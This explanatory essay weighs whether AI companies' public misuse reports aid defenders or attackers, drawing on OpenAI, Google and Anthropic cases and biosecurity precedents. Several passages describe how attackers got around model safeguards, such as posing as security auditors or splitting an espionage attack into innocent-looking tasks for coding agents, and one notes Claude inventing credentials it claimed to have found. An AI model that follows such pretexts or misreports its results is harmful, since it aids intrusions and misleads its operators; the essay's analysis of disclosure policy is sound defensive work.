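# Do detailed public reports of AI misuse help defenders more than adversaries?

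## What AI misuse reports contain and how the practice began

AI companies catch people using their models for hacking, fraud, propaganda and surveillance, and several publish what they find. Views differ on whether detailed reports help defenders more than adversaries. One view is that companies should publish as much as they can, so that likely targets recognise an attack. Another is that they should withhold details because attackers read the reports too. A third is that companies should first share the details privately with organisations that can act on them.

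A misuse report is an AI company's public account of how people used its models for harm and how the company responded. Security professionals call these people threat actors, a term that covers spy agencies, criminal gangs and lone hackers. Many of the early cases were influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them.

### The model: takedown reports on social media

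AI companies adopted the format of their misuse reports from social media companies. In September 2017 Facebook disclosed that about 470 accounts and pages, probably run from Russia, had bought some 3,000 advertisements on its site. Such disclosures became routine at Facebook and Twitter during 2018. The platform would remove a network of deceptive accounts and then publish a takedown report, which described the network and its removal.

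In 2019 Camille François, then at the research firm Graphika, coined the usual name for the framework behind such reports, "ABC", which stands for actors, behaviour and content. It covers who ran the network, how its accounts worked together and hid their origin, and what they posted. Behaviour mattered most. Facebook repeatedly said that it removed networks for deceiving people about who ran them, whatever they posted, so it did not have to judge the opinions themselves. Researchers named the networks so that they could link findings from one year to the next. Twitter shared the most data. In October 2018 it released more than ten million tweets from accounts it linked to Russia and Iran, and anyone could download the archive and redo the analysis.

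In its first report on influence operations, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), OpenAI credited "detailed threat reporting over the years by distribution platforms" and by outside researchers with making its own investigations possible. It used existing names for three of the five operations, including the Russian Doppelganger and the Chinese Spamouflage, and coined names for the other two, including Bad Grammar for a previously unreported Russian operation. It graded all five on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an influence operation spreads beyond its own accounts, and put none above the second step. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) organised its scam cases under the headings actor, behaviour, completions and impact. "Completions" refers to a model's outputs and replaces the "content" heading that a platform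 would use.

Staff also brought the practice with them from earlier jobs. Ben Nimmo, principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team, co-founded the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, then became Graphika's first head of investigations and Meta's global lead of threat intelligence, according to his speaker's biography in OpenAI's *Disrupting Malicious Uses of AI* (2025). He also devised the Breakout Scale in a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution. His career clearly connects OpenAI's reporting to that earlier work, though it can't account for the whole industry's practice.

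The AI companies publish screenshots, short excerpts and paraphrase rather than releasing data as Twitter did. Much of the reason is probably that a chat log may hold victims' names, working attack code, or the private requests of someone the company has misjudged, whereas a takedown archive holds posts that were once public. As a result, outsiders mostly have to take the company's word for what the logs contain.

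An AI company also sees a different part of an operation than a platform does. The platform sees posts arrive and readers respond, while the AI company sees the drafting but often can't follow the text once the user copies it elsewhere. Seeing the drafting sometimes helps investigators connect parts of an operation. In Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025), Nimmo told reporters that OpenAI could not have connected a set of tweets with articles in Latin American news sites without seeing how the operators used AI. The two kinds of company can also act against the same offender. OpenAI disrupted the Israeli firm Stoic's use of its models, and Meta banned Stoic from its platforms, according to KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*.

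Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cannot see how people use them. In one example from the February 2026 report, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, from which OpenAI inferred that the campaign had gone ahead without its model. OpenAI found that the wider effort also relied on locally deployed models, especially Chinese ones.

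### Three series of reports

OpenAI began its series of misuse reports on 14 February 2024 with a brief one, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*. It named five state-linked groups (two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia), described each group's use of OpenAI's models in one sentence, and left the technical detail to a blog post that Microsoft published the same day. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2025), OpenAI described itself as the first AI research lab to publish reports of this kind.

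OpenAI then published collections of cases in May and October 2024, in February, June and October 2025, and in February 2026. After that it turned to smaller reports on one or two operations. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) appeared in June and covered two clusters of accounts, probably Chinese, that pushed messages about data centres and tariffs. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) followed in July, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) in August. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October, covers a Russian operation and an Iranian one. The company has also reissued cases from its older collections as separate pages, including OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024). A report on a single operation can examine it in more detail. For the August report,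 on a sham think tank called the International Burke Institute, OpenAI reviewed 36 articles from the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

Google Threat Intelligence Group, the company's unit for tracking hackers, began its reports on AI misuse in January 2025 with *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*. Google's *AI risk and resilience* later summarised the findings: state-sponsored groups were using Gemini, Google's model, mainly to work faster, and they mostly failed to get round its safeguards. In November 2025, *Advances in Threat Actor Usage of AI Tools* focused on malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs. Four more reports followed in 2026: *Distillation, Experimentation, and (Continued) Integration of AI for Adversarial Use* in February, another in May, *From Prompting to Autonomy* in September, and *Agentic Threat Activity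 Crosses a Significant Threshold* on 16 November. The November report opens with attackers who have moved from typing prompts to running several autonomous AI agents together. Google includes misuse of other companies' AI tools, so its reports are closer to surveys of the threat than to a record of what one company caught on its own service.

Anthropic published reports in March, August and November 2025, the last on a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign that relied largely on AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) followed in September and is much broader, covering activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm: hacking, covert influence, surveillance, fraud, misuse of biology, work on conventional weapons, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic cautions that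 the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel. Other companies presumably choose cases in much the same way, and if so, nobody can tell from these reports how common any kind of misuse is.

### The layers of detail

A company that publishes a misuse report must decide how much detail to include. Its options fall into six layers, from least detailed to most.

1. That misuse happened. The company states what kind of abuse it found and that it banned the accounts. It may add an estimate of uplift, meaning how much more harm an actor can do with AI than without it. OpenAI judged in February 2024 that GPT-4 offered attackers "only limited, incremental capabilities"; Anthropic now assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth.
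2. Who did it. Attribution is a judgement about who was responsible for an operation, and companies hedge it. Anthropic linked one group to Russian espionage, published a handle that one of its operators used, and called its finding consistent with public reporting on the hackers known as Midnight Blizzard. OpenAI stopped shorter in October 2026. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, it pointed to signs of a link between the Russian operation and a known organisation without attributing the campaign to a specific actor. It identified neither the people behind the Iranian operation nor the publications that had run their articles.
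3. Tactics and techniques: how an attacker works, as distinct from the particular tools and addresses used in one attack. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the June collection, has a table of them. One row describes looping scripts that made a model fabricate work histories and references for false job applicants.
4. Indicators of compromise: technical traces, such as a domain name or a file fingerprint, that let an organisation check whether a known attacker has reached it. OpenAI printed two domains in May 2024, one of them previously unreported. Anthropic gives indicators a heading of their own in its Russian espionage case, after a list of the group's malware by name.
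5. Prompts and code: what the actor typed, and what the actor or the model built. Companies mostly paraphrase here. In May 2026 Google described how a group it tracks as UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor, a pretext for getting help with research into software flaws.
6. How the company detected the activity. In general terms Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, an enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. On particular cases companies may disclose where a tip came from and little more: OpenAI wrote that its July 2026 scam investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp.

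The layers are ordered by how much each reveals about a company's evidence, not by risk, and they overlap, especially attribution and detection. To show that some articles on the Burke Institute's website came from a Slavic speaker, OpenAI pointed to the phrase "the Svetofor coalition" in a piece on Germany. *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several related languages, and Germans call that coalition the traffic-light coalition, so a machine translation had evidently left the word untranslated. This detail makes the attribution more convincing, but it also shows the operators a mistake to avoid. In OpenAI's *Phishing and scripting support* (2025), the published evidence is an email address. Someone had registered a ChatGPT account with it, and outside researchers had reportedly seen phishing messages sent from it.

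### "Date Bait": one scam through the layers

OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a partly automated romance scam, which the company named "Date Bait", that targeted Indonesian men and was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month". OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer (a customer whose own software calls the model directly) for running it.

OpenAI names no individuals but says the activity "very likely originated in Cambodia". The activity also fits public reporting on Chinese-led scam operations there. Part of the evidence came from users who identified themselves as scam workers, including one who gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice.

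The tactics get by far the most space. OpenAI divides scams into the ping, which makes contact, the zing, which stirs emotion, and the sting, which takes the money. In this scam, the ping was a set of paid social media advertisements for a dating and escort service called "Klub Romantis", aimed at men through keywords such as "golf", "yachts" and "fine dining". The advertisements led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. It offered a menu of women and relationships, then sent the target to Telegram with a tracking link and a promo code. There, human operators and automated messages steered him to fake dating platforms, where a feed congratulated invented clients on their prizes. A "mentor" then pressed him to complete increasingly expensive "tasks": a VIP card, support for a "chosen girl" in a competition, and a hotel deposit. For the sting, the scammers invented a last round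 of fees and called the payment "the kill". Judging by messages they pasted into ChatGPT, they blocked the victim once he had sent all he could. OpenAI thinks the targeted advertisements were a key driver of engagement, which is useful information for companies that sell advertising.

The text contains almost no indicators. It gives the brand names "Klub Romantis", "LoveCode" and "SexAction", which a wary customer could search for, but no domains, payment wallets or Telegram accounts that a bank or a platform could block.

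OpenAI paraphrases the prompts. The scammers asked for help connecting their software to OpenAI's, translations of messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value, the sum they hoped to extract at the end. The case study includes images of two documents, both with redactions by OpenAI's investigators. One is an excerpt from a daily report, with an entry for each victim. The other is a letter demanding 20.5 million rupiah to correct a fictitious data error. OpenAI's caption converts the sum to $12,000, but at the exchange rate of the time it was closer to $1,200. OpenAI does not explain in the case study how it found the network.

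The weakest part of the "Date Bait" case study is its evidence for the scale of the harm. OpenAI acknowledges that its "primary source of evidence is the scammers' own inputs", which suggest hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day. It could not independently verify either figure. Workers who report to a supervisor have reason to exaggerate, and a "kill" value is only a forecast. The estimate of hundreds of victims a month, at the start of the case study, seems to rest on the same material, so a reader who stops there will be more confident than the evidence justifies. The next case in the collection, a fake service for recovering scam losses, has the same weakness, but OpenAI could cite public alerts from the FBI and from a law firm that the scammers had impersonated. For "Date Bait", it cites general reporting on Cambodia's scam industry but no outside record of this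 scam.

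## The case for publishing in detail, and what defenders gain

AI companies give broadly similar reasons for publishing misuse reports. Anthropic wrote in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that it wanted to help industry, government and researchers strengthen their defences, and promised to keep publishing such cases. By September 2026 it was calling disclosure a responsibility and hoped other developers would recognise the same patterns on their own services. OpenAI wrote in June 2026 that it wanted the public, industry and governments to get better at spotting covert foreign campaigns.

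The argument behind these statements has four premises. A provider sees activity that nobody else can see. Other defenders can act on what it publishes. Exposure deters offenders by making misuse harder, which the companies imply more often than they state. And the public can use the reports to hold the provider to account. The evidence is strongest on visibility and weakest on deterrence.

### What a provider can see

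*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks* compares six sources of evidence on attackers' use of AI, including hacker forums, the traces intruders leave on victims' machines, and AI companies' logs. It rates the logs as the clearest and most detailed. An AI company can read what the user asked for, while an investigator at a breached company has to infer whether AI was involved at all from leftover malware or activity too fast for a human.

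An AI company can sometimes also learn who a user is from their chats. The people running three Iranian propaganda operations used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide their identities, but repeatedly told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were, which helped Anthropic link them to named state institutions. In October 2026, OpenAI caught Russian operatives using ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses. Huo (2026) reports in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that this shed light on campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

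A provider's logs only cover activity on its own service. A consultant in Mali used Claude to engineer a surveillance platform covering roughly 25 million SIM cards, but the platform runs on local models on the customer's premises. Anthropic could see the design work and ban the consultant, but neither affected the finished system. Offenders also split work between providers. A Chinese studio that ran more than 20 deceptive dating apps used Claude to write about 2.36 million messages in two weeks in the voices of invented women and men, while another company's model suggested replies for paid human workers and a third model made the pictures. Any single conversation with Claude looked like ordinary role-play. Some of the work involves no AI. Antoniuk reported that much of the output of a Russian-run research centre in Latin America was original research by local staff, who apparently did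 not know who employed them.

Other organizations sometimes investigate the same activity as the provider. Anthropic found that a surveillance platform linked to the company S2T closely matched a product that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described in 2023. Microsoft had already published a report on the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that appear in Anthropic's Russian espionage case. The premise that only the provider sees an operation is therefore too strong, but the provider does see one stage of it, often an early one, better than anyone else.

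Defenders may gain less from detailed reports if attackers leave hosted models. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks* predicts that they will leave if open-weight models become about as cost-effective, if safeguards become too restrictive, or if most attacks turn out not to need the best models. The most careful attackers would probably leave first, so misuse reports would then describe the less careful ones.

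### The November 2025 dispute

In November 2025, a public dispute began over whether other defenders can act on a misuse report. Two months earlier, Anthropic had detected an espionage operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group and labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

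The human operators chose a target and told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms running defensive tests. Their software broke the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent and gave them to several instances of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude scanned networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. In one example, the operators spent two to ten minutes on work that took Claude one to four hours. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It also said Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as by claiming to have passwords that did not work.

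Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that it gave defenders nothing to act on and that existing tools already detect the off-the-shelf techniques it described. In BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), he suspected that Anthropic had left the indicators out to avoid being "called out". BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer. A security specialist known as djnn told the technology news site The Stack that such a report normally includes domains, file fingerprints, tool names, and advice for response teams. The Stack pointed out that the security firm Volexity had published these details a month earlier about another suspected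 Chinese group that used language models.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked for prompts, code samples, failures and "friction points". Without these, she argued, defenders would find it harder to anticipate what came next. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with organisations that have information-sharing agreements with it, and had not wanted to make them public. He also gave some of the detail Easterly had asked for. He said that people built the framework, which was the hardest part, and that a person reviewed Claude's list of a target's systems before Claude began testing them. He thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without AI.

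Beaumont's complaints are in some tension. If existing tools already catch these techniques, indicators would have added little protection for most organisations. But indicators would still have let an organisation check whether the same group had reached it by a route that did not involve Claude, and let outsiders test Anthropic's account. Klein's reply addresses only the first of these uses, and only for organisations with an agreement.

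Outside checking mattered here. Within a day of the report's publication, Mike Bell, the founder of a security firm, used SC Media's *Anthropic’s AI disclosure* to ask for technical indicators, statements from victims and confirmation from a government. He also quoted a rate of "thousands of requests per second". The report now gives thousands of requests at the peak and a much lower rate of "multiple operations per second". No reader outside the company could have worked out which rate was right.

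Defenders did get something from the report, however. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, added an entry for the campaign. It lists about two dozen techniques, from scanning ranges of network addresses to creating a hidden local account. Security teams use the catalogue to find gaps in their coverage, so "nothing in the report" was an exaggeration. But MITRE's entry largely restates Anthropic's account, so it is not independent confirmation.

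### What changed in 2026

Anthropic published much more technical detail the following year. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity, identified the techniques used and matched them to ATT&CK, which gave 13,873 observations across 482 techniques. Of these accounts, 69% had used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware, and 84.4% had sought help with evading defences. Only 54 had used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network.

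Guru and colleagues also scored each account from 0 to 100 for how much concern it deserved. Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, against 46.8 overall, and the share of accounts with a score of medium or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. They chose accounts with enough detail to map, so the percentages do not describe misuse in general, and they accept that better detection may explain some of the rise. The score also counts actual or potential harm, so an account used inside a victim's network would tend to score higher almost by definition.

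Their most useful finding may be that ATT&CK had no category for what set GTG-1002 apart, which was the software that chained its techniques together. The group had a risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. Anthropic is now discussing new categories with MITRE, and Verizon included some of the data in its 2026 report on data breaches.

At least one security company, Vectra AI, has used the study to check its own products, which detect intruders inside a network. In *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection*, Vectra's Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues (2026) matched the study's techniques against the company's alerts, which also carry ATT&CK numbers. The software detects seven of the techniques they examined, partially covers two and cannot detect five, because most of that work happens on the attacker's own machines. Their advice to concentrate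 on behaviour inside the network suits a company that sells such monitoring. They also seem to misread one category, treating data that attackers took from compromised systems as data from the attackers' own. Still, the comparison needed technique numbers, and a press release without them would not have been enough. Cardiet and colleagues describe only a check on existing alerts, and do not report building a new one or catching anyone.

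In September 2026, Anthropic listed indicators case by case, unlike in its November 2025 report on GTG-1002. For the Chinese dating apps, it published domains, a proxy server's address, two app package names and ten brand names, most of which a platform or a network administrator can search for or block. For a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites, it published an identifier that tied the sites to a single operator.

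Indicators can expire quickly, as in Anthropic's Russian espionage case, GTG-20006. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had begun to detect its malware. If they had, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until no product flagged it, then moved the new version to disposable servers ready for use. A file fingerprint identifies one exact file, so a published fingerprint won't match the rebuilt malware used against the next victim. The group had also automated phishing domain registration. Some of its malware froze security updates on the victim's machine, so a new detection rule might never arrive. Anthropic concluded that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", evade detections faster than defenders can develop them.

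An organisation can still use an expired indicator to search last spring's records and learn whether the group got in. Details of the group's techniques stay useful for longer against future attacks. The group mainly got in through device-code phishing, which abuses a genuine sign-in process to give the attacker access to a victim's cloud email. An organisation that restricts that kind of sign-in blocks the technique, whichever domain the group registers next.

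Defenders often catalogue misuse reports, but it is hard to find examples of a defender catching an intruder because of one. Secrecy may explain some of this. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks* cites a US Justice Department finding that victims report only 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement, and a company that found an intruder this way would have little reason to announce it. In the clearest case of public reporting that led to action, an AI company used someone else's work. The investigative project All Eyes on Wagner had reported on a Russian-funded radio station in the Central African Republic and sent a tip to Anthropic, which then found and removed an account producing the station's propaganda. The project's work helped because it identified the people involved.

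### Do offenders stop?

Most of the evidence on deterrence concerns bans, which are easy to confuse with public exposure. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave life scientists in countries Anthropic does not serve covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days. Within weeks it was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities, and it had changed the software to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic did not publish the case until September, and it withheld the names of the countries and institutions. The ban failed to keep out a determined reseller, but the case provides no evidence about whether publicity would have succeeded.

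Other bans had similar results. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool. One man in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake news went through 29 accounts. Anthropic found a Kenyan operation on Claude after OpenAI passed on a tip about repeat offenders on its own service.

The few cases involving exposure are not encouraging either. S2T was apparently still building surveillance tools in June 2026, more than three years after journalists exposed it. Anthropic first publicised the copying of its models in February 2026 and has since caught seven Chinese labs copying them. Alibaba's campaign alone involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. The Chinese network Spamouflage has lasted longest. OpenAI says the network attacked Western rare-earth companies in 2022,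 in campaigns that outside researchers identified. It was still active in 2024, when OpenAI caught it using the company's models.

Exposure may have hindered these offenders even though they persisted. They might have done more without it, and a company would have no second case to publish about anyone who gave up. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, even suggested to CyberScoop that a Chinese state group might have wanted to be seen, perhaps as a message to Washington, because it had private models of its own and would otherwise have been unlikely to choose Claude. That is speculation, and carelessness or a wish for the best available model would explain the choice just as well.

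Exposure probably does the most damage to operations that depend on people who don't know what they have joined. After OpenAI reported on the Burke Institute, the sham think tank, researchers said it had falsely listed them as affiliates (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*). The Latin Americans who unknowingly worked for a Russian research centre now have a reason to leave. Exposure probably does less damage to an operation run by a Chinese police bureau, which has no unwitting staff to lose.

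### Accountability and self-interest

Companies' reports sometimes reveal failures of their own safeguards, which customers and legislators would be unlikely to learn about any other way. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused a request, but when the user asked again it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the police to "control". In another, it complied over many sessions. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user, but Anthropic admits that its safeguards worked less consistently once the user split the work into smaller pieces.

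Yet Anthropic decides which failures defenders hear about. Bell complained in SC Media that nobody outside the company knew its criteria for disclosure. The September report suggests how selective it is. A 30-day search for activity linked to adversarial state institutions found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary science, while the biology section describes five cases in all.

The harshest version of the complaint came from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. The Stack reported that after the November 2025 report alarmed US senator Chris Murphy, LeCun told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that want rules written to suit themselves. LeCun accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. He was hardly neutral, since Meta had released open-weight models of its own, and Anthropic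 did not ask for restrictions on open models in that report. It did argue that Claude's abilities were crucial for defence. In September 2026, Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot run. That conclusion may be right, but Anthropic selected the evidence for it and would gain from it.

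OpenAI's June 2026 report shows the same problem more clearly. OpenAI depends on new data centres, and it reported that accounts probably based in China were posing as Americans to complain that data centres raise electricity bills. It put the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, found little or no engagement with most of the posts, and acknowledged that the operators were exploiting concerns people already had. The headline of PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* (2026) said the operation had "achieved basically nothing". Even so, Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, expected the findings to fuel claims by Republicans and pro-AI voices of foreign meddling in the debate. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) noted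 that the report echoed recent rhetoric from others in the technology industry. An accurate report can make genuine local opponents look like dupes even when the campaign it describes reached almost nobody.

Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem* offers the best reply. Forrester concedes that the reports are marketing, meant to show customers that the provider detected and stopped an abuse. But only the providers can see this activity, so security teams that dismiss the reports as hype lose information they cannot get elsewhere. Forrester sells advice to those teams, and it is too generous in calling the reports "actionable intelligence" without distinguishing between them. Its main point still holds, because a finding can be true even if a company published it as marketing.

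A company's self-interest is less worrying when readers can check more of its report. OpenAI printed screenshots of the data-centre posts, so a sceptic can see how small the campaign was and dispute its importance. With GTG-1002, the public had only Anthropic's word. Sharing the indicators privately may have protected some organisations, but it left everyone else unable to judge whether LeCun's criticism had merit.

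## The case for holding details back, and what adversaries learn

People who want companies to hold details back start from the fact that a researcher checking a company's account of an attack would want much the same material as a criminal trying to repeat it. After the November 2025 report, for example, Jen Easterly asked to see prompts, code samples and failures, which would have been useful to both groups.

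They take their main concept from philosophy. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm, or helps someone to cause it. Three of the kinds he listed apply to misuse reports:

- A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In a misuse report, the equivalent would be working attack code or the exact prompt that got past a model's safeguards.
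- An idea hazard comes from a general idea with no details attached. Bostrom's example is using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a capable developer needs. A misuse report might spread the idea of splitting an attack into small tasks that each look innocent.
- An attention hazard comes from publicity for something already public. There are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary has to search for the good ones, and defenders who keep stressing one danger shorten the search. A company therefore can't settle the matter by pointing out that a technique is already known.

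Bostrom set out to catalogue these harms. He did not estimate how common or serious they are, or weigh them against the benefits of openness. His paper therefore gives companies a reason to ask about harm, but not to withhold any particular information.

An adversary could learn from a misuse report that a method works, how to carry it out, or how a company catches people who use it. News that a method works mostly helps people who had not thought of trying it, and instructions help people who wanted to but couldn't. Details of detection help people who are already doing it. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic explained how it had tied about 70 fake news sites to one French advertising agency, which had registered the domains within ten weeks and hosted all the sites together. Another agency could spread out its registrations and hosting to avoid being caught the same way.

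### Two precedents from biosecurity

Biologists have argued about information hazards for much longer than AI companies have. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist, told a conference that he had made H5N1 bird flu contagious between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison reached a similar result, also in ferrets, by a different method. The two teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and the US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review them.

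*One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that in December 2011 all 23 board members voted to recommend that the journals remove key details and make them available only to researchers who needed them. The board could not enforce this, but the journals and the researchers agreed. *Science* agreed on the condition that the government produce a written plan for sharing the missing details with responsible scientists who asked. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization called for full publication instead. The board then changed its position. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) records a unanimous vote in March to publish a revised version of one paper in full and a vote of 12 to 6 to do the same with the other.

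The revised papers had more information about how the viruses spread, and the board came to think the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed. One member, Ken Berns, told Holtcamp that the board also changed its position because there was no good international system for passing the details to people who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one. The reversal is weaker support for openness than it looks, because the board gave up on redaction partly for practical reasons.

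Redaction would also have come late. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts that Fouchier had already described his virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", and newspapers had spread the news. The board could still withhold the data, but anyone who had followed the news already knew that the experiment had worked and that experts feared the result.

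The best-known evidence for attention hazards comes from al-Qaeda. After the American-led invasion of Afghanistan, the journalist Alan Cullison bought two computers in Kabul that had reportedly belonged to the group's military chief, Muhammad Atif. They held a message to Atif from Ayman al-Zawahiri, later al-Qaeda's leader, dated 15 April 1999. Al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed biological weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly voicing concern that anyone could make them from materials that were easy to get.

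The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* suggests that an official warning may have triggered al-Qaeda's interest in anthrax. In November 1997, US defence secretary William Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. But former CIA director George Tenet traced the group's interest to the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. If he was right, al-Qaeda learned from another group's attack, which nobody could have kept quiet, and official warnings mattered less.

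Attention did not get al-Qaeda a weapon either. The programme started with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first scientist failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him. The replacement had only a bachelor's degree, and the group abandoned its laboratory after the invasion. Al-Zawahiri had seen the difficulty from the start, and in the same message he called finding a specialist the fastest, safest and cheapest way forward.

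AI makes this precedent more worrying, at least for hacking, because a model can do some of the specialist's work. In spring 2026, a lone French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to develop and debug an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and to build a lab for testing it. If an attacker who has the idea can get the details from a model, withholding prompts and code offers less protection than it once would have. This is a problem for companies because the idea is the hardest part to leave out of a misuse report.

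### Who gains from a detail

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues that the danger of a piece of information depends on who might misuse it. Defenders can share easily discovered information widely if the likely offenders are few and highly skilled, because those offenders probably know it or soon will. But if the likely offenders are many and unskilled, publicising even an obvious trick can be risky, because many of them would never have thought of it. By this test, a method that only an intelligence service could use is safer to publish than one any romance scammer could use. Anthropic now finds individuals running campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. If that is right, more people can act on what companies publish, and companies should be more careful about publishing methods than they were in 2024.

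Lewis and colleagues also compare a dangerous project to a puzzle in which the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous to publish. According to Jacob Klein, the hardest piece of the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 was the software framework around Claude. Anthropic described the framework but did not release its code.

Their main advice is to disclose information in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones. Indicators of compromise, such as domains, fit this advice well. Any network administrator can block a published domain, while its owner learns only that defenders have found it and rival criminals get almost nothing to copy. Prompts and code fit it less well because both defenders and copycats can use them.

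The same paper also gives the best example of secrecy going wrong. In 2013 researchers announced a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence so that nobody could use it to make the toxin, but this also limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received the bacterium, they found that an existing antitoxin worked. The secrecy had made it harder to discover that the original alarm was mistaken.

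Misuse reports are open to the same failure. If a company withholds its evidence of a threat, outsiders lack what they would need to show that it has exaggerated the threat. No one outside the company has approved the decision to withhold it, either. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, objected in WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) that AI companies have to make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. He was talking about which uses of a model count as safe, but deciding what the public may know is the same kind of judgement.

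Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. A company that wants to withhold details should therefore decide what to leave out before it publishes, and avoid drawing attention to the omission.

### What Anthropic withheld about biology

Anthropic said it was withholding the names of institutions and countries, and "the specific biological agents or research techniques involved", from the five biology cases in its September 2026 report. This overstates what it left out, because it named chikungunya virus in the first case, avian influenza in the second and orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in the third, and it outlined what the researchers wanted to achieve. It was stricter about the fifth case and didn't identify the bacterial toxin or the viral protein.

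Naming the viruses probably does little harm. Governments and scientists have discussed them as dangers for decades, and a name without a method is far from enough to make a weapon. Drawing attention to the viruses is the more likely hazard, because readers now know which ones laboratories with state or military links were studying with help from American AI.

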